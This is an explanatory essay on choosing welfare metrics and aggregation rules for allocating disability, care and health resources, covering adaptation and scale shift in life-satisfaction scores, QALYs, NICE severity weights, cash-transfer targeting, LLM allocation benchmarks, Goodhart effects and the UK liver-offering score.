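People adapt to some events more than others. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used German panel data to follow people through events such as divorce, widowhood and unemployment. Satisfaction recovered after divorce but showed little sign of recovery among men who stayed unemployed. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi later found that people in Germany also became less satisfied when they fell into poverty, and that their satisfaction stayed low for as long as they remained poor.

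These findings suggest that, at least in a rich country, people who fall into poverty go on minding it. This weakens the common objection that a satisfaction score will ignore poor people because they have grown used to poverty. The surveys cannot show much about people who have been poor all their lives, because those people have no better-off period to compare with. Research on disability has the same gap, since someone like Ben, disabled since birth, never went through the change that these studies measure.

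Differences in adaptation can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose unemployment and a disability each lower life satisfaction by 1 point at first, and people later recover half the loss from the disability but none of the loss from unemployment. A service that ends unemployment will eventually count for twice as much per year as one that removes the disability. That is reasonable if disabled people's lives have improved, but not if they give higher ratings to lives that are no better.

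### Has the feeling changed, or the scale?

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the difference in two equations. Let c stand for a person's circumstances, a for their aspirations, h for how satisfied they feel and f for the way they turn that feeling into a number. If lower aspirations make people feel more satisfied, then

reported satisfaction = f(h(c, a)).

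If lower aspirations change only how people use the scale, then

reported satisfaction = f(h(c), a).

The two equations can produce identical survey answers. Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated the two processes and that both probably occur.

Prati and Senik estimate scale shift using people's memories of how satisfied they were. Suppose a group of people reported an average satisfaction of 7 last year, before they became disabled, and report 6 now. When asked today how satisfied they were a year ago, they give an average of 8. The recorded loss is 1 point, but on the scale they use today it is 2. Prati and Senik treat the gap between the original and remembered ratings as scale shift, after correcting for ordinary memory error. They estimated that error at 0.12 points by asking Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to recall how satisfied they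 had been.

The correction can make a large difference. Ukrainians reported about the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when Prati and Senik accounted for how people in 2023 remembered their lives five years earlier, they estimated a fall of about two points. The raw scores would be a poor guide for an agency deciding whether Ukrainians needed help.

For disability the evidence is much weaker. Prati and Senik also analysed a German panel from the 1980s that included 348 new disabilities:

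| Event in the past year | Raw change in satisfaction | Corrected, if the scale stretches | Corrected, if the scale shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became disabled | −0.14 | +0.09 | −0.15 |
| Became unemployed | −0.84 | −0.50 | −0.74 |
| Stopped being unemployed | +0.92 | +1.92 | +1.04 |

"Stretches" means that the best possible life moves further from the worst, while "shifts" means that both move together. None of the three figures for disability differs from zero at the 5 per cent level, and they cover only the first year, before much adaptation could have happened. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found that unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how Britons use the scale. These effects were typically in the same direction as the effects on satisfaction. This suggests that people who lose a job give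 the same life a higher score than they would have before, and so understate the harm. The German figures for people who found work fit this pattern, but those for people who lost work do not.

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, tested for stretching without relying on people's memories. If each point on the scale now covers more satisfaction than it used to, the same event should change people's scores by fewer points. In German data from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five events, including bereavement and unemployment, fell by about 35 per cent. Harrison attributes this to stretching, but the events may also have become less painful, for example because unemployment carries less stigma. Either way, an agency should not use an effect size from the 1990s to predict how many points a service will add today.

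The weak point of Prati and Senik's method is its reliance on memory. In earlier work, they found that happy people overstate how much their lives have improved, and unhappy people overstate how much theirs have worsened. Someone made unhappy by a disability may therefore overrate the years before it, and the method will count part of that error as scale shift. Brickman's accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, against 3.32 for the comparison group, and it is hard to believe that they had all been so unusually happy. A contented person like Dev may instead underrate his past, which could hide a real shift.

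Oswald and Powdthavee had also considered scale shift, and they gave two arguments against it. Long-standing disability continued to lower satisfaction, which seems inconsistent with people fundamentally changing how they use the scale, and scores on a mental distress questionnaire also recovered. These arguments rule out a complete shift but not a partial one. The questionnaire is also an imperfect check, because people answer many of its questions by comparing themselves with how they usually feel, and what is usual changes after years of disability.

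For an allocation system, it matters when the shift happens. If Dev started rating his life more generously years ago, the error largely cancels out of his gain. But if the help itself changes his standards, the measured gain is wrong. Once he can leave the house when he likes, he may imagine a much better life as a 10. Suppose that after a year of help he reports 7.2 but now rates his life before the help at 5.5. On the scale he uses today, his life is 1.7 points better, which comes to 34 WELLBYs over 20 years and would put him ahead of Carla.

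### Should contentment weaken a claim?

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared some preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. These preferences, now usually called adaptive preferences, form unconsciously, and Elster distinguished them from a deliberate decision to want different things. He argued that a theory of justice is wrong to rely only on satisfying people's wants if those wants exist only because people had few options.

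Amartya Sen applied the idea to measures of happiness. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region, had learned not to expect good health. Martha Nussbaum gave a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Malnourished women without a reliable supply of clean water in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Nussbaum concludes that a government should secure certain central capabilities for everybody, including people who have not complained about lacking them.

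Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that disability is a "mere difference", objects to applying this reasoning to disabled people. A doctor can examine a widow and find that she is ill, but a critic who calls a disabled person's contentment adaptive must already believe that being disabled is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. If the critic then discounts disabled people's testimony because they are disabled, nothing they say could count against the critic's view. Barnes points out that someone could use the same argument to dismiss gay people who say they are happy to be gay.

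Her objection is strong against any agency that wants to "correct" disabled people's answers. Suppose an agency decides that Ben's 7 is inflated and enters a 5. With a neutral point of 3, his ten years would count as 20 WELLBYs instead of 40, and he would lose his place to Carla, who scores 30. The correction would bring back the disability discount that the life-satisfaction score had removed.

The agency can believe Dev's answer without refusing him help. The cheerful disabled man in Sen's lecture still has a claim to help with getting around, and Nussbaum's argument does not depend on contented people being mistaken about how they feel. An agency can therefore take contentment as a reason to value a disabled person's life highly without using it as a reason to withhold a wheelchair.

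Satisfaction deserves more weight in one decision than in the other because they concern different losses, though this might look like counting Dev's satisfaction only when it helps him. Ben's satisfaction is good evidence that he would lose a life he values if he died. But if Dev goes without help, he loses the ability to do many ordinary things, and his satisfaction is poor evidence of how much that matters. A drawback of the policy is that money spent on Dev might have relieved somebody who was miserable.

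### The opposite problem in health scores

QALYs usually rely on the public's ratings, and the public often rates a disability as worse than the people who live with it do. Pan, Skroumpelos and colleagues (2026), in *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs*, list this "disability paradox" among the difficulties of basing QALYs on patients' own ratings. (Several of them work for the drug company Merck, which has an interest in how agencies value its products.)

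Switching to patients' ratings would help some disabled people and hurt others. Ben's health weight after treatment is 0.60, and without his disability it would be 0.85. Suppose people who share his disability would rate his health after treatment at 0.80.

| | Public's rating (0.60) | Patients' rating (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving Ben's life for ten years | 6.0 QALYs | 8.0 QALYs |
| Curing his disability for the same ten years | 2.5 QALYs | 0.5 QALYs |

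The two rows always add up to 8.5, so a rating that makes his life count for more makes a cure count for less. The new UK value set has a similar effect, although it still comes from the public. Patients' ratings would bring Ben level with Carla if people in chronic pain rated their condition no more favourably than the public does.

Paul Menzel, Paul Dolan, Jeff Richardson and Jan Abel Olsen examined in 2002 whether patients' adaptation should affect health weights. They distinguished several kinds of adaptation. Some patients acquire new skills, switch to activities they can still do or find different goals, while others deny that they are ill, forget what full health was like or lower their expectations. New skills make a patient's life go better, so they are a good reason to accept a higher rating, and a much better reason than denial. A patient's single rating combines all of these,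 so an agency cannot decide how to treat adaptation just by choosing whom to survey.

In 2008, Dolan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that preferences about health states, whoever expresses them, are a poor measure of what living in those states is like. People asked to imagine being unable to walk tend to think about the shock of losing that ability, but someone who has used a wheelchair for years spends much of the day thinking about other things. They therefore recommended measuring experience more directly. A study that Oswald and Powdthavee cite did so by asking kidney patients on dialysis about their mood at moments during the day, and found little evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people.

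Measures of experience would correct the public's mistakes about disability, and would probably give more weight to conditions that people keep noticing, such as Carla's pain. But they would not help Dev. If his mood is already good, personal help has little room to improve a mood-based score, just as it has little room to improve his life-satisfaction score.

### Checks a designer can run

The designer should first compare people who have the same practical difficulties, such as being unable to wash without help, but who became disabled at different times, and see whether the system predicts smaller gains for those disabled longer. The comparison also shows whether the system allows for future adaptation. Suppose a man became disabled last year, has the same needs as Dev and reports a life satisfaction of 5. Without help, it would rise by half a point a year until it reached 7, and with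 help it would be 7.2 from the start.

| | Calculation | WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|
| New case, assuming he stays at 5 without help | 20 × 2.2 | 44 |
| New case, allowing for adaptation | 2.2 + 1.7 + 1.2 + 0.7 + (16 × 0.2) | 9 |
| Dev | 20 × 0.2 | 4 |

A system that treated the new case's 5 as permanent would put him ahead of Carla and credit him with eleven times Dev's gain. Allowing for adaptation removes most of the difference, and the rest reflects four years in which he really would report lower satisfaction than Dev. The designer should estimate the path of recovery from repeated answers by the same people, because comparing different people can hide a recovery altogether, as the two models of British disability show.

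The agency should also ask questions whose answers depend less on people's standards, such as how often they left home last week, how many hours they spent waiting for someone to help them, and whether they could have visited a friend if they had wanted to. If Dev reports a 7 and a full week of work and friends, he has probably adjusted well. If he reports a 7 but has not been outside for a month, the agency has found a need that his satisfaction score does not show. He has that need whether he has lowered his hopes or changed how he uses the scale.

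To look for scale shift, the agency can ask people after a year of help how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were a year ago. It can then compare the second answer with the one they gave at the time. Prati and Senik recommend also asking people, at least once, how satisfied they were two weeks ago, to estimate memory error. The results are more useful for groups than for individuals. Prati and Senik had to discard the most extreme cases from their panel data, in which a few people's answers implied that the scale had grown tenfold or moved by 10 points in a year.

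A simpler question is whether people feel more or less satisfied than a year ago. *Why you should measure subjective changes* (Kaiser and Prati, 2025) compares answers to this question with the difference between two yearly scores. Life events such as job loss and childbirth explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation in the direct answers as in the score differences. The paper also cites British data in which 37 per cent of people whose score had not changed said they felt better or worse than the year before. If most people who receive personal help say their lives have improved while their scores barely move, the scores are probably missing part of the benefit. But the question relies on memory, and people may want to be polite about a service they hope to keep.

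Finally, the designer should rank everyone with and without the satisfaction term. In the running example, replacing satisfaction with capability has this effect:

| | Rank by WELLBYs (neutral point of 1) | Rank by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Joint first | Second |
| Ben | Joint first | Third |
| Carla | Third | Fourth |
| Dev | Fourth | First |

In a real system with several terms, the designer can remove the satisfaction term, leave the others unchanged and list the people whose rank changes most. Some changes are expected, because satisfaction measures things that the other terms leave out. Carla may drop because the remaining terms undervalue relief from pain. It is a warning sign if many people with long-standing disabilities rise and also report many things they cannot do. Caseworkers should then review a sample of these people's files before the system refuses anyone because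 their predicted gain in satisfaction is small.

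## Decide between helping the worst off and helping those who gain most

The QALY, WELLBY and capability rankings of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev all used a plain sum. An agency can keep its metric but change that rule, which may give the places to different people.

### One metric, several rules

Suppose there is only one place to allocate. Ella is at level 4 on a welfare scale, and the place would raise her to 5. Finn is at 8, and it would raise him to 9.5.

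A plain sum adds up everyone's levels, so it favours Finn, who gains more. A prioritarian sum first converts each level with a function that flattens as levels rise, such as a square root or a logarithm, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the levels together. A Rawlsian rule, loosely based on the work of John Rawls, compares options only by the level of the worst-off person under each.

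| Rule | Help Ella (5 and 8) | Help Finn (4 and 9.5) | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 13 | 13.5 | Finn |
| Sum of square roots | 5.06 | 5.08 | Finn |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.69 | 3.64 | Ella |
| Product (Nash) | 40 | 38 | Ella |
| Worst off only | 5 | 4 | Ella |

With logarithms, Ella's gain counts as 0.22 and Finn's as 0.17. The Nash rule always gives the same ranking as the sum of logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Both favour the person with the larger percentage gain, in this case Ella, who gains 25 per cent while Finn gains 19 per cent.

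Under the worst-off rule, Ella would get the place even if she gained only 0.01. The rule also gives no basis for choosing when the worst-off person is beyond help. If a third person were stuck at 3, for example, the lowest level would be 3 whether Ella or Finn got the place.

Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, bring the plain sum, the Nash rule and the worst-off rule into one formula:

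welfare = (Σ wᵢuᵢ^q)^(1/q),

where uᵢ is a person's level and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If q is 1, this is a plain average. It approaches the Nash rule as q approaches 0, and the worst-off rule as q falls towards minus infinity. With equal weights, Ella gets the place once q is below about 0.39.

### Are priority weights arbitrary?

The law professor Matthew Adler sets out a method for applying such rules to real policies in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). The analyst converts each possible outcome into a list of welfare levels, one per person, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. An aggregation rule then ranks the lists. Because a policy's effects are uncertain, each policy could lead to any of several lists, so the analyst also needs a way to rank the policies themselves.

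Under uncertainty, a prioritarian's choice can depend on whether they judge expected or final welfare levels. Suppose two people are both at 4. One policy would raise both to 6.2, while another would toss a coin, raise the winner to 9 and leave the loser at 4. A prioritarian who judges expected levels would choose the coin toss, because it gives each person an expected level of 6.5. One who adds up the logarithms of the final levels would choose the certain policy, which scores 3.65 against 3.58 for the coin toss. The certain policy leaves nobody at 4, but both people might have preferred the gamble.

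The usual objection to priority weights is that they are arbitrary. Ella gets the place with a logarithmic function but not with a square-root function, and no experiment can show which is correct.

Defenders can reply that a plain sum is also a choice, because giving everyone equal weight is a position on how to distribute value, as Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*. That is true, but it shows only that every rule needs a defence.

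People can judge the trade-offs a function implies. With a logarithmic function, a small gain for someone at level 4 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone at level 8. With a square-root function, it counts 1.4 times as much. An agency can ask officials or the public whether they would take a point from someone at 8 to give someone at 4 half a point, or 0.7 of a point. The answers will differ, but they should rule out many functions. The agency can then report which decisions depend on the choice among the remaining functions.

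The choice of zero is harder to defend. Suppose the levels are life-satisfaction scores and the agency measures them from a neutral point of 3. Ella then goes from 1 to 2 and Finn from 5 to 6.5. A sum of square roots now favours Ella, by 0.41 to 0.31, while a plain sum would still favour Finn because their gains are the same as before. So an agency that gives priority to people with low satisfaction has to choose a neutral point even when nobody's life is at stake. Another family of rules that Pardeshi and colleagues use, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, avoids this problem because adding the same amount to everyone's level never changes the ranking.

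The agency must also decide which part of a life to look at. If a person's level is the number of QALYs they have left, a place takes Ben from 0 to 6 and Carla from 8 to 16. Taking the square root of each level turns these gains into 2.45 and 1.17, so the place goes to Ben instead of Carla. A much milder function, such as raising each level to the power of 0.83, would also favor Ben. But if Ben were 70 and Carla were 30, she might well be worse off than Ben over their whole lives.

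### NICE's severity weights

NICE has used a simple form of priority since January 2022, when it replaced extra weight for treatments at the end of life with extra weight for severe conditions. University of Sheffield's *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* defines severity as the future health that people lose under current care. NICE measures it in two ways:

absolute shortfall = QALYs that average people of the same age and sex can expect − QALYs that patients can expect

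proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall / QALYs that average people can expect.

Both use discounted QALYs. OHE gives the cut-offs:

| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 85% | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 QALYs or more |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

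Ana and Ben will die without treatment, so they lose all their future health and qualify for the 1.7 weight. Assume that average people of Carla and Dev's age have 20 years left at a health weight of 0.85, or 17 QALYs. Carla can expect 8 QALYs without treatment, a shortfall of 9 QALYs or 53 per cent, and Dev's shortfall is smaller, so neither qualifies for extra weight.

| | QALYs gained | Severity weight | Weighted QALYs |
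|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8.5 | 1.7 | 14.45 |
| Ben | 6.0 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| Carla | 8.0 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Dev | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |

Ben takes Carla's place. He needs a weight above 1.33 to overtake her, so 1.2 would not have been enough. But severity weights do not remove the disability discount. Ben still scores lower than Ana because of his disability, and the gap has grown from 2.5 to 4.25. If another patient like Ana joined the queue, Ben would lose his place again.

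The weights are also a crude form of priority. When a condition's proportional shortfall rises from just under 95 per cent to 95 per cent, the same gain counts for 42 per cent more. A change of value set could push a condition across a cut-off without the patients changing, and NICE commissioned a study of that effect when it consulted on the new health weights. Because a dying 85-year-old and a dying 25-year-old both lose 100 per cent of their future health, they get the same weight, although the younger patient loses far more years.

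The charge of arbitrariness is partly justified here. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* criticises NICE for giving little explanation of how it arrived at the cut-offs and weights. Money seems to be part of the explanation. A question to ministers in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments* (2026) refers to a requirement for "opportunity cost neutrality", which roughly means that the new weights should take no more from other patients than the old end-of-life rule did. That is a reasonable limit on spending, but it gives little guidance on how much priority severely ill people deserve. A public dialogue run by NICE recommended testing whether weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match what the public thinks.

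### When the poorest gain less

The choice between these two goals would matter little if the worst off always gained the most. In the model in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, helping people in order of need also produces the largest total gain, and most of Sharma and Wilder's trials gave this idea some support.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a trial in 653 Kenyan villages, analysed in *Targeting Impact Versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022). In villages the researchers chose at random, the charity GiveDirectly gave households with thatched roofs about $1,000, roughly 75 per cent of what an average household spent in a year. The researchers surveyed households between 9 and 31 months after payments were scheduled to start.

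They took 16 traits that real programmes use to identify the poor, such as household size and ownership of major assets. With data on 4,749 households, they trained one model to predict how little each household would consume without the money and another to predict how much the money would help. They always made these predictions for households left out of the training data. They then compared the half of households that the first model ranked as most deprived with the half that the second ranked as gaining most. (Some households were in both.)

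Without the transfer, people in the most deprived half consumed 45 per cent less than people in the half that gained most. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64 per cent more in the half that gained most than in the most deprived half. Income and assets showed the same pattern, though the gains differed less. Household size was the strongest predictor of both need and benefit. Larger households were better off per person and gained more from the transfer, perhaps because they could spare a working-age member for a new venture.

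Haushofer and colleagues then asked whom a planner should choose, using welfare functions that gave different degrees of priority to the poor. Even with the strongest priority they tested, 64 per cent of the best recipients were outside the most deprived half when the goal was consumption, and 41 per cent were when the goal was income. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), concludes that choosing people only by deprivation is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive".

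That description seems too strong for a choice between the two halves. Under a sum of logarithms, an extra dollar is worth about 1.8 times as much to someone who consumes 45 per cent less, which slightly outweighs a gain that is 64 per cent larger. If ε is 1.5, as Ferranna and colleagues suggest for money weights, the dollar is worth about 2.5 times as much. This calculation uses only group averages, and the researchers report similar results with functions of this type. Their main point also still holds, because a planner who can use both predictions will do better than one who has to choose a whole half.

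There are other reasons not to generalise too quickly. The two halves gained equally on an index based on problems such as skipping meals, although total food consumption rose more in the half that gained most. Households headed by widows tended to gain less, so a system that targets the largest gains could deepen existing inequalities. Paul Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board, though it is not clear which result would have benefited the charity.

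Predicting gains is also harder than predicting poverty. When the team used ordinary regression instead of a method designed to predict a programme's effects, the predicted gain for the chosen households was more than double the actual gain. An agency that made this mistake would think it had found people who were very poor and able to benefit greatly.

### Training a model for welfare

Most machine-learning models learn to make accurate predictions, and an agency adds its values afterwards, if at all. Rosenfeld and Xu want developers to train them to maximise

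welfare = E[w(x) × u(x, y; π)],

where u is how much a person with traits x and outcome y benefits under the allocation rule π, and w is the weight the planner gives that person. They describe a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass a required exam with extra help. An accurate model will not show how much passing would benefit each student, and some of the students it selects may not want the help. Accuracy also matters most for borderline students, because an error about them is more likely to change who gets a place.

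I-CAN, WISeR and the American health score all had gaps between a prediction and a benefit, so the general argument is persuasive. But the formula cannot supply the priority weights, w. Officials may also find the weights harder to see once developers have built them into a model's training. It would be safer to keep them in a separate, published file that the training program reads.

Pardeshi and colleagues study a planner who does not yet know how much each person benefits. In each round, the planner has k units of a resource, such as tutoring slots, to share among n people. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each person's average benefit. It treats the top of each range as the true value, finds the chances of getting a unit that would maximise the chosen welfare function, and draws recipients using those chances. It then updates the ranges for the people who received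 a unit. People whose benefit is uncertain have wide ranges, so the algorithm tends to select them early. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with a planner who already knew how much each person benefits grows roughly with √(nkT), so making the programme four times as long roughly halves the average loss per round.

The model assigns a welfare level of zero to people who receive nothing, so the choice of rule affects the result more than it appears to. Suppose an agency entered the QALY gains of the four people in the running example. A plain sum would guarantee places to Ana and Carla. The Nash rule with equal weights would give all four a one-in-two chance, much like the lottery that John Harris proposed. The worst-off rule would guarantee a place to Dev, who gains least, and leave the other three to compete for the remaining place. It would treat Dev as the worst off only because the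 agency had entered welfare gains instead of the welfare levels the rule requires. The model makes more sense for its intended use, in which the same people can receive help repeatedly.

### Rules that change in a crisis

Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in an emergency switch to those most likely to survive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) works out what a consistent version of this policy would look like.

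Software could switch back and forth forever if it follows the obvious rule, which is to use a plain average when welfare is below some threshold and the worst-off rule when it is above. Suppose a hospital is in crisis when welfare, measured as the chance of survival, is below 50 per cent. One patient has a 30 per cent chance, another has 60 per cent, and the only ventilator would multiply either chance by 1.5. In a crisis, the software gives the ventilator to the stronger patient. Average survival becomes 60 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the worst-off rule applies. Under that rule, the ventilator goes to the weaker patient. The worst-off person's chance becomes 45 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the plain average applies again.

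Echenique and colleagues avoid the loop by requiring the level of welfare that sets the rule to match the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, welfare v solves

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest, which gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

As welfare rises, the worst-off person counts for more.

| Survival chances without the ventilator | v if the weaker patient gets it | v if the stronger patient gets it |
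|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | **0.488** | 0.462 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.171 | **0.182** |

When everyone's chances are cut by two-thirds, the ventilator goes to the stronger patient instead of the weaker one. Under a plain sum or the Nash rule, such a cut would never change who gets it.

Under the central axiom, a society that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one should still prefer it when everyone's welfare shrinks in proportion. This describes emergency guidelines well but does not justify them. The paper also works out the opposite axiom, under which the worst off get *more* priority in bad times. Its example is governments that shifted education spending towards vulnerable students during crises. An agency has to decide which axiom it accepts. If disabled patients have lower chances of survival, the hospital version of the central axiom will put them at the greatest disadvantage when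 places are scarcest.

### Which rule do language models follow?

An agency that asks a large language model to allocate a resource may never choose a rule. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in that position. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned paid tasks, such as maths problems, to a team of 12 smaller language models with different abilities. The team members earned a commission whether or not they succeeded.

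The researchers measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means everyone got the same number of tasks. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. The overall score was fairness multiplied by efficiency. The researchers told the models to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and showed them both measures after every round.

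| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 models (range) | 0.42 to 0.64 | 35 to 69 | 18.0 to 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Members with the best record | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian by default. The models concentrated work on a few members, but a competent utilitarian would have done far better, since none of them reached 60 per cent of the efficiency of the simple rule that favoured the best record. Choosing at random beat 15 of the 20 models on the overall score, and both simple rules in the table beat all 20. One reason is that several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, relied heavily on the initial ability scores even as results came in. A welfare office would have a similar problem if a model kept relying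 on an applicant's old file over what had happened since.

The models' priorities were also easy to shift. In a test of ten models, promising a reward for equal shares or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23. Appeals to fairness as a value raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03 across the models. Most models shared the work less equally when the researchers limited them to a one-sentence explanation, and they didn't consistently become more efficient. An agency that limits the length of a model's answers to save money could therefore change who gets help.

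The recipients in the test were programs with no needs, so it measured whether models spread work evenly, not whether they would put a badly off person first. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and might do better. Even so, an agency has little reason to leave the rule to any model. Giving the next task to whoever has had the fewest takes only a few lines of code, which the public can read. A language model could still help estimate from case files how well off people are and how much they would gain, provided the agency checks that small changes in the prompt do not alter those estimates too.

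## Test what happens when the metric is optimised hard

The running example has only six possible pairs of people, which leaves software little room to exploit a flaw in the metric. A real system might search through thousands of people and influence who gets invited to apply, how staff record applicants' condition and when anyone measures the results. I call this kind of strong search hard optimisation.

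Goodhart's law is the idea that a good measure tends to stop being one when people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about the British government's failure to control inflation through money supply targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes his original version, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it". People may learn to raise the metric without doing any good, but a metric can also fail when nobody responds to it.

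### High scores are partly luck

Suppose an agency scores 100 options, and each score is the option's true benefit plus an error:

score = benefit + error.

Benefits and errors are independent, both follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the agency picks the option with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 on average, but the true benefit will be only about 1.8. The winner came first partly because it was good and partly because its error was favourable. With bell curves,

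expected benefit = score × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of error),

which in this case halves every score.

An agency that expected a benefit of 3.5 will get less, but it has still chosen well. A random choice would have produced an average benefit of 0, and choosing with a perfectly accurate score would have produced 2.5. A wider search also helps, because the winning option's benefit keeps rising even though the shortfall grows too.

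That changes when errors have heavy tails, meaning very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Suppose one record in 1,000 also contains a gross mistake, such as a figure in the wrong units, that adds 20 to the score.

| Options searched | Winning score, ordinary errors | True benefit, ordinary errors | True benefit, with rare gross mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
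| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose the metric grossly overrates about one option in 1,000. A set of 100 options will usually contain no such error, but a set of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the software will pick it. Searching ten times as many options therefore makes the result worse. If errors have no upper limit and their tail is heavy enough, an extremely high score mostly indicates a large error, and the expected benefit of the chosen option falls back towards the average.

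A pilot on 100 case files could therefore go well and the full system still fail, even with the same formula and data quality. Ordinary errors can cause serious problems too. Choosing the highest predictions was probably part of why ordinary regression overstated the gains so badly in the Kenyan cash-transfer study.

### Resources drain from whatever the metric omits

An error-free metric can still do harm if it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model in which a person gives a machine an incomplete goal.

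The person cares about L goods, and their welfare U rises with each of them. The goods compete for limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each good. Each good has a minimum level. The machine's goal includes only some of the goods, and the machine keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

The first result is that if the machine reaches a final state, every good missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If a missing good were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase one that is included, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

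That might be an acceptable price if the measured goods mattered enough. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is not. Take any level of welfare u, however low. If an omitted good can fall far enough, maximising the score will eventually push welfare down to u or below. This holds for every incomplete goal of this kind if, and only if, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact for every u. Loosely, that means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the "sensitivity" of a good as the extra welfare it brings for each extra unit of resources. If sensitivity falls towards zero as a good becomes plentiful, the condition holds under some further technical assumptions.

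Their example is a social media feed, but the same arithmetic applies to a care service. Suppose the service provides washing, meals, company and outings, and total welfare is the sum of the four levels. The squares of the levels cannot add up to more than 100, so each good becomes harder to improve as its level rises. The agency's metric counts only washing and meals.

| | Washing | Meals | Company | Outings | Metric | Total welfare |
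|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the metric tracks welfare very well, because people badly need washing and meals. Past the middle row, every further improvement in the score makes people worse off, and they end up worse off than when they started. The first year's results would have justified an agency in keeping the metric, but not in expecting it to work as well in the fifth year.

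The theorem assumes that all the goods draw on the same resources, that the goal never changes and that the machine pursues it to the limit. Public bodies rarely meet all these conditions. A hospital's scheduling software cannot take money from the bus service, and a legal minimum standard stops an omitted good from falling indefinitely. The theorem is better read as a warning about the direction in which allocations will drift. If software uses QALYs to allocate a single budget for treatment and care, money will move away from people like Dev.

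### A liver score with a five-year horizon

The UK's liver-offering score is a real case of an omitted good, and nobody had to game it. Before 2018, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, donated livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient by estimated need. Since March 2018, software has ranked most adults on a national list by their Transplant Benefit Score, which is

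expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

When a liver becomes available, NHS Blood and Transplant offers it to the patient with the highest score. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 inputs to the score about the patient, such as age and blood-test results, and six about the donor.

The score counts survival only up to five years, because the developers lacked data on longer periods, so it ignores the additional years that younger patients could gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain the effect in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Most groups of patients can expect about 4.5 of those five years after a transplant, so the score depends mainly on how long they would live without one. Younger patients tend to live longer without a transplant, which lowers their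 scores. The other figures in this table are invented.

| | Patient aged 35 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years without a transplant | 2.5 | 1 |
| Years with a transplant, counting five at most | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Gain within five years** | **2.0** | **3.5** |
| Years with a transplant, counting all of them | 30 | 12 |
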